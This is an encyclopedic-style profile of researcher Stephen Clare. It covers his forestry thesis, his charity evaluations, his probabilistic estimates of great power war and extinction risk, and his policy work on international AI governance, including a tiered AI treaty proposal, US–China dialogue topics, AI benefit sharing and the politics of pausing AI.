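# Stephen Clare: career and views on great power war, international AI governance and AI safety

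## Education and career

Stephen Clare is a researcher and writer who works on war between great powers (states with global interests and the military strength to defend them) and on the international governance of artificial intelligence. He was one of the two lead writers of the International AI Safety Report 2026, which assesses the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and how developers and governments might manage those risks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, the EU and the UN, nominated the members of the panel that advises him (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Clare also wrote two long articles for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes research and advice on careers that do good. They cover great power war and stable totalitarianism, meaning a totalitarian regime that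 lasts for many millennia or for ever.

He came to all this from tropical forestry.

### Education

Clare's first degree is an Honours Bachelor of Arts and Science from McMaster University in Ontario. Soon after finishing it, he was a fellow of the Studio Y programme at MaRS, an innovation centre in Toronto. According to MaRS's undated biography from that time, *Stephen Clare*, he spent four years at McMaster "avoiding specialization" in an interdisciplinary programme, co-edited a student magazine, and worked as an undergraduate researcher and teacher. Sustainability was the common theme of his projects.

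He then took a master's degree at McGill University in Montreal. According to the title page of his thesis, *The Trouble with the Trees* (Clare, 2018), the degree was an M.Sc. in Renewable Resources, with a specialism in the American tropics. GovAI, a later employer, lists it as a master's in Natural Resource Sciences, which is the name of the department.

The thesis is about community-based forestry, in which people who live near a forest take a larger part in managing it. The approach spread quickly from the 1990s, on the theory that locals know the forest and have a stake in keeping it, but results were mixed. Clare collected data in Panama between February and May 2017 and assessed the country against six published conditions for success: secure tenure, workable regulation, strong governance, access to markets, viable technology and a supportive bureaucracy. He concluded that Panama was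 not fully ready, either politically or economically. Studies elsewhere had found similar problems, as governments were reluctant to hand over power and communities lacked technical skills.

For a second part of the thesis, Clare ran a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, on the abstracts of 1,112 research articles from 1990 to 2017. He found that carbon storage was among the subjects becoming more common. The Panama study became a journal article, *Assessing the potential of community-based forestry programs in Panama* (2019), which Clare wrote with his two supervisors, Ruiz-Jaen and Hickey.

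Later in his career, Clare again asked whether institutions existed that could make an arrangement that looked good in theory work, as he had about Panama, though his later work did not involve forests.

### Charity research at Founders Pledge

Clare next worked at the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), as a programme analyst, and then at Founders Pledge, according to his profile on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. He gives no dates for the UNDP post, which may have come before his master's degree. In a comment to a discouraged job-seeker, he recalled sending out almost 30 applications after McGill before accepting an offer from Founders Pledge. GovAI, which later hired him, was among the organisations that turned him down.

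In another comment, he suggested that employers are probably too cautious in hiring, because they see the harm a bad hire does but never see what they lost by rejecting someone excellent. He added that a bad hire can eventually be let go, which limits the damage somewhat, while the benefits of a great hire could grow very large. He wondered whether he had struck the right balance in his own hiring decisions.

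Clare was an applied researcher at Founders Pledge, a charity whose members, mostly entrepreneurs, commit to giving away part of what they make when they sell their companies. Its researchers advise members on where to give. Founders Pledge's page on a colleague, *Lorcan Clarke*, describes an applied researcher's job as looking for high-impact funding opportunities in less explored areas of giving.

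Founders Pledge's *Compassion in World Farming USA* is one product of this. The evaluation has no byline, but Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography lists it under Clare, dated 3 November 2020. The AI-generated abstract in that entry mistakenly describes Clare's report on great power war. The charity evaluated is the American arm of a group that Peter Roberts, a British farmer, founded in 1967 to end factory farming. It campaigns for laws against especially cruel practices, works with companies on welfare standards, and tries to get people to eat less meat.

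Part of the case for funding the charity is the scale of the problem. It had made broiler chickens a priority, and American farms slaughter 8.8 billion of them a year. Breeders have selected these birds to grow so fast that many develop defects. The charity had also taken part in campaigns after which companies including Whole Foods, Subway and Burger King made welfare pledges. It tends to cooperate with companies, which Founders Pledge thought a useful complement to other groups' confrontational approach.

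The case for the charity, however, relies mostly on other people's judgement. An advisory committee of Founders Pledge staff and some members of Farmed Animal Funders, a donor group, had recommended it, and Founders Pledge stated that it had "not independently assessed the impact" of the work. Founders Pledge disclosed that both it and the charity had received money from the same large funder, Open Philanthropy. It was less sure of the charity's newer campaigns against meat-eating than of its corporate and legislative ones, and unsure whether the global agreement the charity hoped for, to replace factory farming, was feasible. It included no estimate of animals helped per dollar. A donor who distrusted the committee would have to rely on the charity's track record, some of which, such as its role in European bans on battery cages and veal crates, comes from the charity's own account.

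In a forum comment, Clare used numbers to argue against replacing beef with chicken for the climate's sake. Even if this diet reduced emissions as much as a plant-based one, it would save about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. He estimated that a $4 donation to Founders Pledge's climate fund would achieve the same in expectation, or $10 a tonne. Meanwhile, each beef meal replaced with chicken means 200 times as many animals slaughtered. He was willing to bet that no reasonable estimate of climate damage and of the moral value of farmed animals would make this a good trade. His argument depends heavily on the fund's cost per tonne being as low as he estimated, though the ratio of animals does not.

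By late 2021, Clare's focus was shifting to great power conflict. The reading list in EA Forum's *Great power conflict* dates his Founders Pledge report on that topic to 29 November 2021. The following month, Clare (2021) posted *Animal Welfare Cause report, Founders Pledge* on the forum, so his work on the two topics overlapped for a while.

### The Forethought Foundation and 80,000 Hours

Clare joined the Forethought Foundation, a small research organisation led by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, as a research fellow. He worked on MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which argues that improving the very long-run future is a moral priority of our time. He has since defended parts of the book. When another forum user suggested that non-existence might be better than the world as it is, Clare cited the surveys in its ninth chapter, in which most people judge their lives worth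 living. He conceded that animal suffering complicates the picture a lot.

After the book was finished, Clare began researching war. According to his profile in November 2022, he was assessing how likely a great power conflict is and what its long-term effects would be. He drew on this research for *Great power conflict*, an article he published with 80,000 Hours in mid-2023. It is a problem profile, the organisation's term for an article that judges a global problem by its scale, how neglected it is and how solvable it is. His second article, *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, followed in 2024.

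Clare seems never to have worked for 80,000 Hours, although its website carries two long articles by him. None of his profiles lists it as an employer, though they go back as far as the UNDP. He is also not among the staff, board or advisers on 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team* page as of 20 November 2026, though that alone is weak evidence, since he could have left before then. The organisation does publish outsiders, such as Greg Lewis, an external adviser who has guest-written several articles. People who assume Clare worked there are probably misled by the summary of the war profile, which he and 80,000 Hours posted jointly on the forum, and by his link to MacAskill. MacAskill, his boss at Forethought, co-founded 80,000 Hours, and two of MacAskill's former chiefs of staff now work there.

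### AI governance

In the war profile, Clare had urged readers to build expertise where international conflict meets another major problem, such as the risks of advanced AI. He then took a post of this kind himself, as a senior research associate in the Global AI Risks Initiative at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. He must have started after November 2022, when he was still at Forethought. In the May 2024 version of his profile, he wrote that the initiative aimed to support the creation of international institutions to manage the development of advanced AI.

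From CIGI he moved to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which had rejected him years before. GovAI produces research and expert advice for governments and companies. Its *Annual Report 2023* traces its mission, to "positively shape AI's lasting impact on the world", back to 2016. Clare was GovAI's research manager. According to its profile of him, written while he worked there, he oversaw research processes and programmes. The exact dates are unclear, but he probably moved there after May 2024.

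The job title also appears on Works in Progress' *Stephen Clare*, his author page at an online magazine about science and progress. The page has also caused a mistake, because a banner near the top links to an article that looks like Clare's work. The article is about Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister who in 1958 persuaded the World Health Organisation to try to eradicate smallpox. The reading list in EA Forum's *Viktor Zhdanov* credits the 2020 article to Saloni Dattani, and the same banner runs on unrelated pages, such as Works in Progress' *Issue 20*.

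Clare does not appear to hold a post at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a University of Oxford research centre that studies the technical and policy sides of AI governance. Neither his own profiles nor GovAI's biography of him mentions one, and the 2026 safety report gives him no Oxford affiliation. Readers might assume he has a post there because he has written with people who belong to the initiative. One is Ben Bucknall, an affiliate of the initiative according to MATS's *Benjamin Bucknall*, who led a chapter of the safety report and is listed in it with an Oxford affiliation. The initiative also shares people with GovAI. Robert Trager, a social scientist who leads the initiative with the machine learning specialist Michael Osborne, according to AI Governance Initiative's *About*, is also GovAI's international governance lead. Andrew Sutton, whose entry is directly below Clare's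 on GovAI's list of affiliates, is a visiting fellow at the initiative.

### Present role

By November 2025 Clare was a lead writer of the safety report. The second Key Update, one of the short reports published between full editions, lists him and Carina Prunkl, of the French research institute Inria, as lead writers (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), as does the full report of February 2026. Both list his affiliation as "Independent". A week after the full report was published, he appeared as lead writer on a podcast from CSIS, a Washington think tank, *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026).

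Biographies of him disagree about where he works, mainly because old ones stay online. The dated ones fall into a fairly clear order, ending with GovAI's *Team* list:

| Date | Source | Clare's position |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Clare, forum profile | Research fellow, Forethought Foundation |
| May 2024 | Clare, forum profile | Global AI Risks Initiative, CIGI |
| May 2025 | Clare, forum profile | Past posts only |
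| November 2025 | Bengio and colleagues | Lead writer, "Independent" |
| February 2026 | Clare and colleagues | Lead writer, "Independent" |
| 19 November 2026 | GovAI, team list | Affiliate |

An undated copy of his forum profile lists him as currently at CIGI. That copy is almost certainly older than the one from May 2025, because it shows a lower total score from other users' votes (4,320, against 4,579), and these scores mostly go up.

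Clare's descriptions as "independent" and as a GovAI "affiliate" are probably compatible, because GovAI's affiliates mostly work elsewhere. Its founder, Allan Dafoe, is an affiliate and holds a senior post at Google DeepMind. Jade Leung is an affiliate and is chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. GovAI lists its employees separately, including five research managers, and Clare is not among them.

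His current work is less clear. GovAI's entry for him in November 2026 lists him as "Lead Writer for the next edition" of the safety report, which, taken literally, means he is working on a third edition. But the entry had the same wording in April, and it may be left over from before the 2026 report came out in February. No biography names a new post since then, so his affiliation with GovAI is the most recent position that can be stated with confidence.

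## The risk of war between great powers

Clare had no academic background in international relations when he began studying war, so he read several book-length surveys of the research and spoke to about 20 experts. His estimates appeared in the 2021 Founders Pledge report, three 2022 forum posts and the 2023 80,000 Hours profile. The profile now gives AI more weight than it did at first. He mainly wanted to know whether a war could lead to an existential catastrophe, an event that causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's long-term prospects.

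### From tension to catastrophe

Clare regards great power conflict as an existential risk factor, a condition that makes existential catastrophes from other causes more likely. Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report* (2021) lists five pathways: a failure to cooperate against some global threat, a technological disaster, nuclear war, permanent totalitarian rule, and a war that leaves humanity too weak to survive the next disaster. The report attributes most of the risk to the first two, which can happen without any fighting. It therefore recommends that donors focus on emerging technologies, the subject of Founders Pledge's later *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*. It also recommends Track II diplomacy, which consists of unofficial meetings between scientists or businesspeople from rival countries.

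*Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (Clare, 2022) compares the pathways by giving each step a probability and multiplying them. For example, Clare estimated a 1% chance that a war would lead to a global totalitarian takeover and a 1% chance that the takeover would then be permanent, for a combined probability of 1 in 10,000. His total risk was 1% to 2% by 2100. More than 99% of it came from powerful weapons not yet invented, so the total is mostly a guess about unknown technology. It also leaves out the harm that tension does to cooperation, which Clare found too uncertain to model. He reported that several of the academics he consulted "kind of hated" the model. They objected that it had no rogue states and no feedback loops, such as new weapons raising tension further.

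In the 80,000 Hours profile, Clare describes three routes to disaster. The first is tension itself. During the Cold War, the number of nuclear warheads rose from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986, and the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing a treaty against them. The second is a war that escalates until it directly causes an existential catastrophe. The third is a war that humanity survives but that changes which countries and values dominate afterwards, perhaps for a very long time. Clare is least sure about the third route because such changes can also be for the better. For example, the Allied victory in World War II preceded a wave of democratisation.

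### The long peace

Clare starts from a base rate, the frequency of an event in the past. Over the last 500 years there have been about two great power wars a century, which suggests a 2% chance each year and about an 80% chance of at least one by 2100 (1 − 0.98^77 ≈ 0.79). At the same rate, there was only about a 20% chance of having no great power war since 1945, so either the world was moderately lucky or something made these wars less likely.

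The political scientist Bear Braumoeller thought it was mostly luck. In *Only the Dead* (2019) he searched two centuries of data for points where the rate of conflict changed by more than chance would explain. He found no general decline, only a drop around the end of the Cold War. His data come from the Correlates of War project, a standard record of wars since 1816. But the project lists just 23 states in 1816, nearly all of them European, and Europe was then unusually peaceful, so a global decline since that time could be missing from the data.

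The psychologist Steven Pinker is the best-known advocate of the opposite view, that peace has become durable. Supporters of this view credit nuclear deterrence, trade, democracy and international institutions. Clare finds the deterrence explanation plausible, although India and Pakistan fought a small war in 1999 when both had nuclear weapons. He accepts that trade helps, but notes that it was also at a record high just before World War I. The evidence that democracies rarely fight each other impressed him, but it cannot explain why the United States and the Soviet Union stayed at peace, and it is little reason for reassurance about China or Russia.

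Clare ended up between the two camps, a little closer to the optimists. In *How likely is World War III?* (2022), he began with 65% confidence that the risk was still 2% a year and 35% confidence that it had fallen to 0.4%. Seventy-seven years of peace would be 21% likely if the risk had stayed constant and 73% likely if it had fallen. Updating on that record gave him 35% confidence in constant risk and 65% in durable peace. Weighting the two forecasts accordingly gives a 45% chance of a great power war by 2100.

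Someone who began with 80% confidence in constant risk would get 55%, and someone who began with 40% would get 35%. The answer is not very sensitive to the starting point, but the four-fifths reduction is also an assumption. Clare also admitted that it is hard to judge the arguments for durable peace without hindsight. Five forecasters from the group Samotsvety considered the same question and estimated 23.5%, about half his figure.

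### What counts as a war

The profile repeats the 45% and gives a 22% chance of a major war before 2050 if the risk is constant over time. That is slightly too high, because at a constant rate, 45% over 77 years is 0.77% a year, or about 19% by 2050. The 22% probably comes from his two-hypothesis model, which gives 21% or 22%, depending on whether one counts from 2022 or 2023. In that model, each year of peace makes durable peace more credible, so the risk is higher in the early decades.

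Clare's headline figure is higher, at about a one-in-three chance of some great power war before 2050 (a footnote gives 30%). It covers any conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year and at least one of the US, China, Russia and India on each side. The 22% is based on the political scientist Jack Levy's much stricter count, which includes only wars that involved at least two-thirds of the great powers of their day. A bloody border war between China and India would count towards the 30% but not towards the 22%. The looser standard also makes the long peace shorter, since American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea until 1953 and China and India went to war in 1962.

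Different definitions could easily account for the whole gap, although Clare does not derive one figure from the other. Forecasts he cites from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, differ by far more. In March 2023, its users gave a 20% chance of a third world war with over 10 million deaths before 2050. Their median date for a war between any two of the ten biggest military spenders was 2048, which implies about a 50% chance of one by then.

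Clare's estimates over time also need careful comparison. The 2021 Founders Pledge report gives a "one-in-three chance" of a war on the scale of World War II over 100 years. By February 2022, he put the chance of a war that bad by 2100 at around 10%. The 2023 estimate is also one in three, but for a far smaller kind of war.

### Why leaders might fight, and the AI race

Most wars have been deliberate, and Clare expects that the next great power war would be too. He borrows a list of five causes from the economist Chris Blattman: leaders who do not suffer the consequences of war, the desire for glory or revenge, uncertainty about a rival's strength, misjudgement, and commitment problems. A great power war could also start by accident. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and nuclear-armed fighters took off to protect it.

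He sees a commitment problem at the centre of relations between the US and China. If one country is growing faster than the other, a bargain that is fair today will look unfair in 20 years, and neither side can credibly promise not to reopen it. The declining side may prefer to fight while it is still ahead. Taiwan is the most likely trigger, because both countries see their reputations and interests at stake there.

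An AI race could make this problem much worse, because the balance of power might shift in a few years instead of several decades. The profile gives three reasons for a government to fear falling behind. The economy of a country with AI that can do most human jobs might grow at an unprecedented rate. The country might also automate much of its army or learn to track and disable a rival's nuclear arsenal, which would undermine deterrence. It might win allies by sharing the technology's benefits. A government that expected its rival to gain such a lead could attack first, or race ahead itself and neglect safety.

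The argument requires only that leaders believe AI will deliver these things, whether or not it does. But there is little evidence that they would go to war over it. Clare's main example, the American export controls on advanced chips, shows that the US is willing to slow China down, but not that either country would fight. In 2022 he thought it was wrong to speak of an arms race in military AI, because the programmes were still a small part of military budgets. 80,000 Hours now counts great power war among the top problems humanity will face as it develops advanced AI, but the estimate of one in three is the same as in 2023, despite the added material on AI.

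### The forecasts since 2023

The forecasts in the profile are also from 2023. Metaculus has since updated three of them, on the pages TomL (2021), in *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?*, Stevens (2021), in *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?*, and Metaculus' *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*

| War | In the profile | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| US–China, before 2035 | 17% (June 2023) | 15% (November 2025) |
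| US–Russia, before 2050 | 20% (June 2023) | 10% (October 2025) |
| World War III, before 2050 | 20% (March 2023) | 22% (September 2026) |

Only the forecast for the US and Russia has moved much. Small changes mean little, because in November 2025 the site gave the same 15% chance of a US–China war before 2050 as before 2035, which would leave no risk between those years. In a video from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, *How Likely Is a War With China?*, Hooper (2026) likewise judged a major war unlikely in the near term but expected tensions to remain high.

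These forecasts are a rough check on Clare's 30% estimate. The profile also cites a 19% chance of war between China and India before 2035. If the three possible wars were independent, the 2023 forecasts would give a 46% chance of at least one. The later forecasts, combined with the older figure for China and India, would give 38%. But the wars are not independent, since a general rise in tension would make all three more likely, so the combined chance is lower. Clare's estimate still looks reasonable.

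### How bad a war could get

Most wars stay small, but a few become enormous. Among the 95 wars between states in the Correlates of War data, the median number of battle deaths is 8,000 but the mean is 334,000. Almost 17 million battle deaths, about half of the total, occurred in World War II. That war killed some 66 million people, including civilians.

Braumoeller described this pattern with a power law, a curve on which each tenfold increase in size makes wars rarer by the same factor. If the curve holds for wars large enough to kill everyone, any new war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of doing so. At the past rate of about one war every two years, a century would bring about 50 wars and a 1.5% chance of extinction.

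Clare thinks 1.5% is too high, although he sees reasons for a higher estimate. Many of the wars in the data involved cannons and horses, and the figures omit civilians. But an extinction-level war would have to be more than 100 times larger than World War II. The logistics would be extraordinarily complex, and nearly every leader would want to stop before everyone was dead. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours had made a similar objection to Clare's earlier estimate of about 1% by 2100, arguing that a war would be unlikely to continue once 90% of people were dead.

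It is also uncertain whether war deaths follow a power law. For *How bad could a war get?* (Clare and Martin 2022), Rani Martin reviewed six papers and a book that had fitted power laws to war deaths. The fit was plausible every time, but only two of the papers had tried other curves, and in both, the alternatives also fit well. Clare and Martin then looked for a physical limit on the size of wars. They concluded that 19th-century armies could probably not have killed everyone, but found no strong reason to rule this out for biological weapons or military AI.

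In the profile, Clare therefore tried a second method, adding up the risks from different weapons. 80,000 Hours had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear weapons in the next 100 years at about 0.01%, and he attributed half of that, 0.005%, to major conflict. He then assumed the same 0.005% for each of biological weapons, AI, other future weapons and conventional war, for a total of 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000. Only the nuclear figure is based on a separate estimate. The equal shares are also hard to reconcile with his model from the previous year, in which future technologies made up nearly all the risk.

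Clare estimated the chance of an extinction-level war this century at 0.025% to 1%. Smaller wars are more likely, but their long-term effects are much less clear. He thinks a war that killed 800 million people would be about three times as likely as one that killed eight billion. He guessed that smaller wars add about the same amount of risk again, so he doubled the range to between 0.05% and 2%.

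### A far lower estimate

Vasco Grilo, who writes frequently on the EA Forum, thinks even the bottom of that range is far too high. For *Can a war cause human extinction?*, he analyzed in December 2023 the share of the world's population that died as combatants in each year from 1816 to 2014. He fitted 111 types of curve to the worst tenth of the years and used the median of the 100 best fits. This gave a yearly extinction risk of 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, or about 1 in 16 trillion.

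Almost all of the disagreement comes from the choice of curve. When Grilo fitted a power law to his data, he got 0.0122% a year, practically the same as the 0.0124% implied by Clare's earlier estimate. The averaging method matters just as much. With the mean of the 100 curves instead of the median, the risk is 0.132% a year, about ten times Clare's figure. Grilo preferred the median because a few extreme curves dominate the mean. Another forum user, Ryan Greenblatt, replied that extreme curves should dominate when nobody knows which curve is right and the danger lies in the extremes.

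Clare agreed with Grilo that his own earlier estimate was too high and that he should have allowed for other curves, but he thought Grilo's estimate was much too low. He argued that new weapons and globalisation had made World War II possible, and that the range of possible wars had probably widened again since. With over 12,000 nuclear warheads in the world and research on biological weapons continuing, he could not believe an estimate of about one extinction every 15 trillion years.

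Grilo then pointed out that Clare's estimate implied that about 15% of wars that killed a tenth of humanity in a year would go on to kill everyone. Clare found this way of looking at it compelling and acknowledged that his estimate might be about ten times too high. That would put the risk at roughly 0.1% this century, which is still within the profile's range for an extinction-level war.

Aaron Clauset, whose research on the statistics of war both Clare and Grilo used, commented on Grilo's draft that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science". His criticism applies equally to the 1.5% that Clare rejected. Past wars are not enough to establish the probability of one 100 times larger than any of them, so any estimate depends mostly on beliefs about modern weapons. Clare's argument about weapons is stronger, since Grilo himself accepts that weapons technology could justify a much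 higher estimate than his. But because the estimate depends on such beliefs, Clare's own range is also largely a matter of judgement.

### Why he sends most readers elsewhere

Despite these numbers, Clare advises most people who want to reduce existential risk not to work on great power war in general. He estimates very roughly that 13,000 people in the American government, think tanks and universities already work on the most relevant issues. It is also hard to know what to recommend. Nuclear deterrence, for example, may have made great power wars about ten times rarer but also about ten times larger, in which case its benefits and harms roughly cancel out.

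His main argument compares general work on preventing conflict with work on one specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe. Reducing tension would lower five risks at once: conventional war, nuclear war, biological weapons, AI and future technologies. But he guesses that reducing the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than reducing one specific risk by the same amount. If the general work is ten times harder and has five times the benefit, it is about half as effective. He would recommend it only to people who expect to be two or three times better at it than at the alternatives.

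Clare warns that this calculation is very rough and could easily be wrong. The factor of five probably overstates the case for working on conflict, because by his estimate only half of the nuclear risk comes from major conflict. The five risks are also unlikely to be the same size. If AI is much the largest, as many of 80,000 Hours' readers believe, the case for working on it directly is even stronger.

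He suggests narrower problems for people who are unusually well suited to the field. They could become experts on a dangerous relationship, such as the one between the US and China, study the effects of sanctions and deterrence, or work on keeping weapons of mass destruction under control. They could also work on crisis management, as the economist Thomas Schelling did when his research helped bring about the hotline between Moscow and Washington.

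## International cooperation on AI and the risk of permanent dictatorship

Of these narrower problems, Clare chose to work on competition between states over AI. He co-wrote four policy papers on it in 2024 and 2025. In a solo article, he described how the kind of institution he was helping to design could come under a dictator's control.

### Competition as a root cause

The first of the four is the joint Founders Pledge and CIGI report on great power competition and transformative technologies. Its online introduction has no byline, but three later texts that Clare wrote or co-wrote cite it as "Clare and Ruhl 2024", so his co-author was almost certainly Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge.

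Clare already regarded tension between great powers as an existential risk factor. He and Ruhl argued that rivalry makes governments race for military superiority, suspect each other's intentions and build secretive bureaucracies. They examined seven effects of this competition, which fall into three groups: a higher risk of war, more accidents, and the spread of dangerous technologies to more countries. For some of these effects, they were unsure whether competition makes things worse or better.

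Their suggestions for donors include research on how to improve the safety culture of government bureaucracies, measures against proliferation and better assessment of threats. Their main doubt was whether anyone could make progress, since states have strong reasons to compete and people inside governments have reasons to encourage competition.

### A treaty with four levels of risk

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare et al., 2024) proposed a treaty under which states would first agree on goals, principles and procedures, and then negotiate specific commitments in separate protocols, as they do under the UN climate convention. This would allow faster action, because an urgent protocol would not have to wait for a contentious one. The paper's two lead authors are Clare and Duncan Cass-Beggs, who headed CIGI's Global AI Risks Initiative.

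The paper sketches nine possible protocols, on subjects from sharing AI's benefits to military use. The first to be negotiated would cover public safety, meaning mainly the use of AI as a weapon and the loss of human control over it. It would sort AI systems by the risk they pose to the world:

| Assessed risk | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Each government regulates as it likes |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets global standards |
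| Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may build and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may build the system until adequate safety methods exist |

A council would make the political decisions, including where to set limits. A scientific commission would assess risks, an agency would set standards and check compliance, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. Only the joint laboratory would be allowed to train systems above the licensing limit.

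The paper cites nuclear power as a guide to how much risk is tolerable. Regulators there typically require the chance of severe core damage to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. If scientists disagreed about an AI system, the council would use the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. The treaty could therefore be very mild or very strict, depending on the results of risk assessment, a science that Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe as still in its infancy. Hardly any system would have to go to the laboratory if AI advanced slowly and control methods improved, but if AI advanced quickly and control methods didn't improve, even the laboratory would hold back from training the strongest models it could.

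The paper acknowledged that much of the technology for detecting large training runs was not ready, and that it was unclear whether anyone could give reliable safety assurances for a technology without precedent. It also gave no settled answer to why a state would join institutions that limit what it can build.

Villalobos and Maas (2024) had already assessed this type of treaty from a legal angle in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, which thanks both Clare and Cass-Beggs for comments. Villalobos and Maas judged such a treaty imperfect but perhaps the most tractable option, if it combined a wide scope with specific obligations on issues where states already converge. The CIGI proposal only partly meets that condition. States share an interest in avoiding catastrophe, as the proposal argues, but in 2024 governments were not converging on leaving the most powerful AI to a shared laboratory.

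People who design such agreements have used the proposal. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) includes it in a review of proposed treaties, and the Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* draws on it for a list of building blocks. Both works come from researchers and campaigners rather than governments.

### Common ground between the US and China

No treaty of this kind would work without the US and China. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, covers what the two countries could usefully discuss. Clare is one of its eight authors. The May 2025 version is titled *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) and gives Clare's affiliation as GovAI.

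The two governments had already signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which acknowledges that advanced AI could do serious harm. They had also held one round of official talks on AI and agreed to limit its role in the control of nuclear weapons.

To find further common ground, Siddiqui and colleagues analysed 44 documents from the two countries, including government policies and companies' own rules, in the original languages. They adapted a coding scheme from AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, to record the risks and preferred remedies described in each text. They then rated the overlap between the countries on each topic as strong, moderate or weak. Both sides worry about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems, for example, and favour consulting a wide range of groups. The researchers recommended that diplomats build on topics like these.

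The method is a sensible way to draw up an agenda, but it has weaknesses. The paper includes no formal measure of how often different coders agreed. Documents also go out of date. President Trump rescinded one of the American texts, President Biden's executive order on AI, on 20 January 2025, the day the first version of the paper came out. Two governments can also express the same worry in writing when neither is willing to let the other inspect its data centres.

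*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, offers some support for starting small. Writing shortly before a meeting of American and Chinese officials on AI risks, they looked at precedents such as the two countries' talks on military safety at sea. They found that such talks can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical out of them. Their proposed dialogue would begin with shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, a much smaller step than a joint laboratory.

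### What other countries would gain

Most states do not develop advanced AI, and a treaty might commit them never to try. One possible incentive to agree is AI benefit sharing, which would spread the gains from advanced AI to countries that would not otherwise receive them. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) examined the idea for GovAI. Clare is listed as one of three primary authors, out of eight authors in total.

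They found three motives behind calls for benefit sharing. Some people want faster growth in poorer countries, where most of the world's nearly 700 million extremely poor people live. Others want those countries to be able to develop and regulate AI themselves, so that they do not depend on foreign systems they cannot influence. The third motive is geopolitical. A leading state might share AI to win allies and markets, or offer access only to countries that adopt safety standards. The US did something similar in the 1950s with Atoms for Peace, its programme for promoting civilian nuclear technology.

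Clare, Manning and Dennis, in their own summary of the report, compare three things that could be shared:

- **Resources for developing AI**, such as computing power, data and training for engineers. These do most for a country that wants its own AI industry, but they also spread technology with military uses and could slow progress at the frontier.
- **Access to finished systems**, for example through lower prices in poorer countries. This is probably easier to arrange, but it needs safeguards against misuse.
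- **Money**, such as a share of AI companies' profits. Recipients can spend it as they choose, but it is hard to set up and gives them no say in how AI develops.

The motives can conflict. If a country comes to rely on shared AI, the provider can threaten to cut it off. That is a serious drawback for anyone who wants poorer countries to be independent, but a leading state may see it as an advantage. Using benefits to support a treaty has the same problem, since access only encourages countries to follow safety rules if the provider can take it away.

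The effect on an AI race is also uncertain. A state that expects a share of the benefits has less to fear from losing, so it may take fewer risks. But Dennis and colleagues cite models in which shared technology brings a lagging state close enough to the leader that it decides to race. Sharing money seems less likely to have this effect, though Dennis and colleagues do not say so when they discuss races.

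Benefit sharing may also be partly redundant, because companies want customers everywhere. As of January 2025, OpenAI excluded only seven UN member states entirely from ChatGPT. But a chatbot is not much use without reliable internet, and the report recommends starting with digital infrastructure and applications that serve development goals, since these carry little risk. It leaves more ambitious schemes to an international forum, possibly the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

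### Pausing AI

The best-known proposal in public debate for limiting dangerous AI is to pause its development, which was the subject of the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate* in September 2023. The following month, in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, Clare (2023) advised campaigners to learn from people who oppose new housing near their homes. These opponents usually ask for homes that are affordable, attractive and not destructive to habitats, rather than saying they are against housing. If no developer can meet the conditions, nothing gets built. Clare's example was the Campaign to Protect Rural England, which helped shape the country's restrictive planning system in the 1940s.

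He suggested that campaigners ask for something similar for AI. A company would have to prove that a new model was safe before releasing it, or even before training it. The requirements might include independent audits, public risk reports and compensation for workers who lose their jobs to automation. He thought this would be harder to argue against than a halt, and closer to what people worried about AI want, since most of them also hope for its benefits.

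The first version was franker than the one that replaced it a day later. It described regulations that "ostensibly" aim at safety, and ended by accepting that the demands might stop AI from being built for a while. After some feedback, Clare cut both passages and added that his proposal was not about pausing AI. The change matters less than it seems to, because he also wrote that nobody knows how to mitigate the grave threats from advanced AI. If so, no company could pass the test, which one commenter pointed out amounts to a pause. The top tier of the CIGI treaty is similar, since it is a ban that ends once someone can show that the system is safe enough.

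In the strongest reply, a commenter argued that housing is a poor comparison because housebuilders are much weaker than AI companies and governments do not compete to build houses. The commenter added that extreme demands can make moderate ones look reasonable when the opposition is tougher. The climate group Extinction Rebellion demanded that Britain reach net zero emissions by 2025, and the much milder target of 2050 became mainstream, though it is hard to know how much the protests contributed. Public opinion was also less hostile to a pause than Clare's title suggests. In a survey that another commenter reported, 51% supported a pause on AI research and 25% opposed it, while 70% wanted regulation like that for food and drugs and 21% did not.

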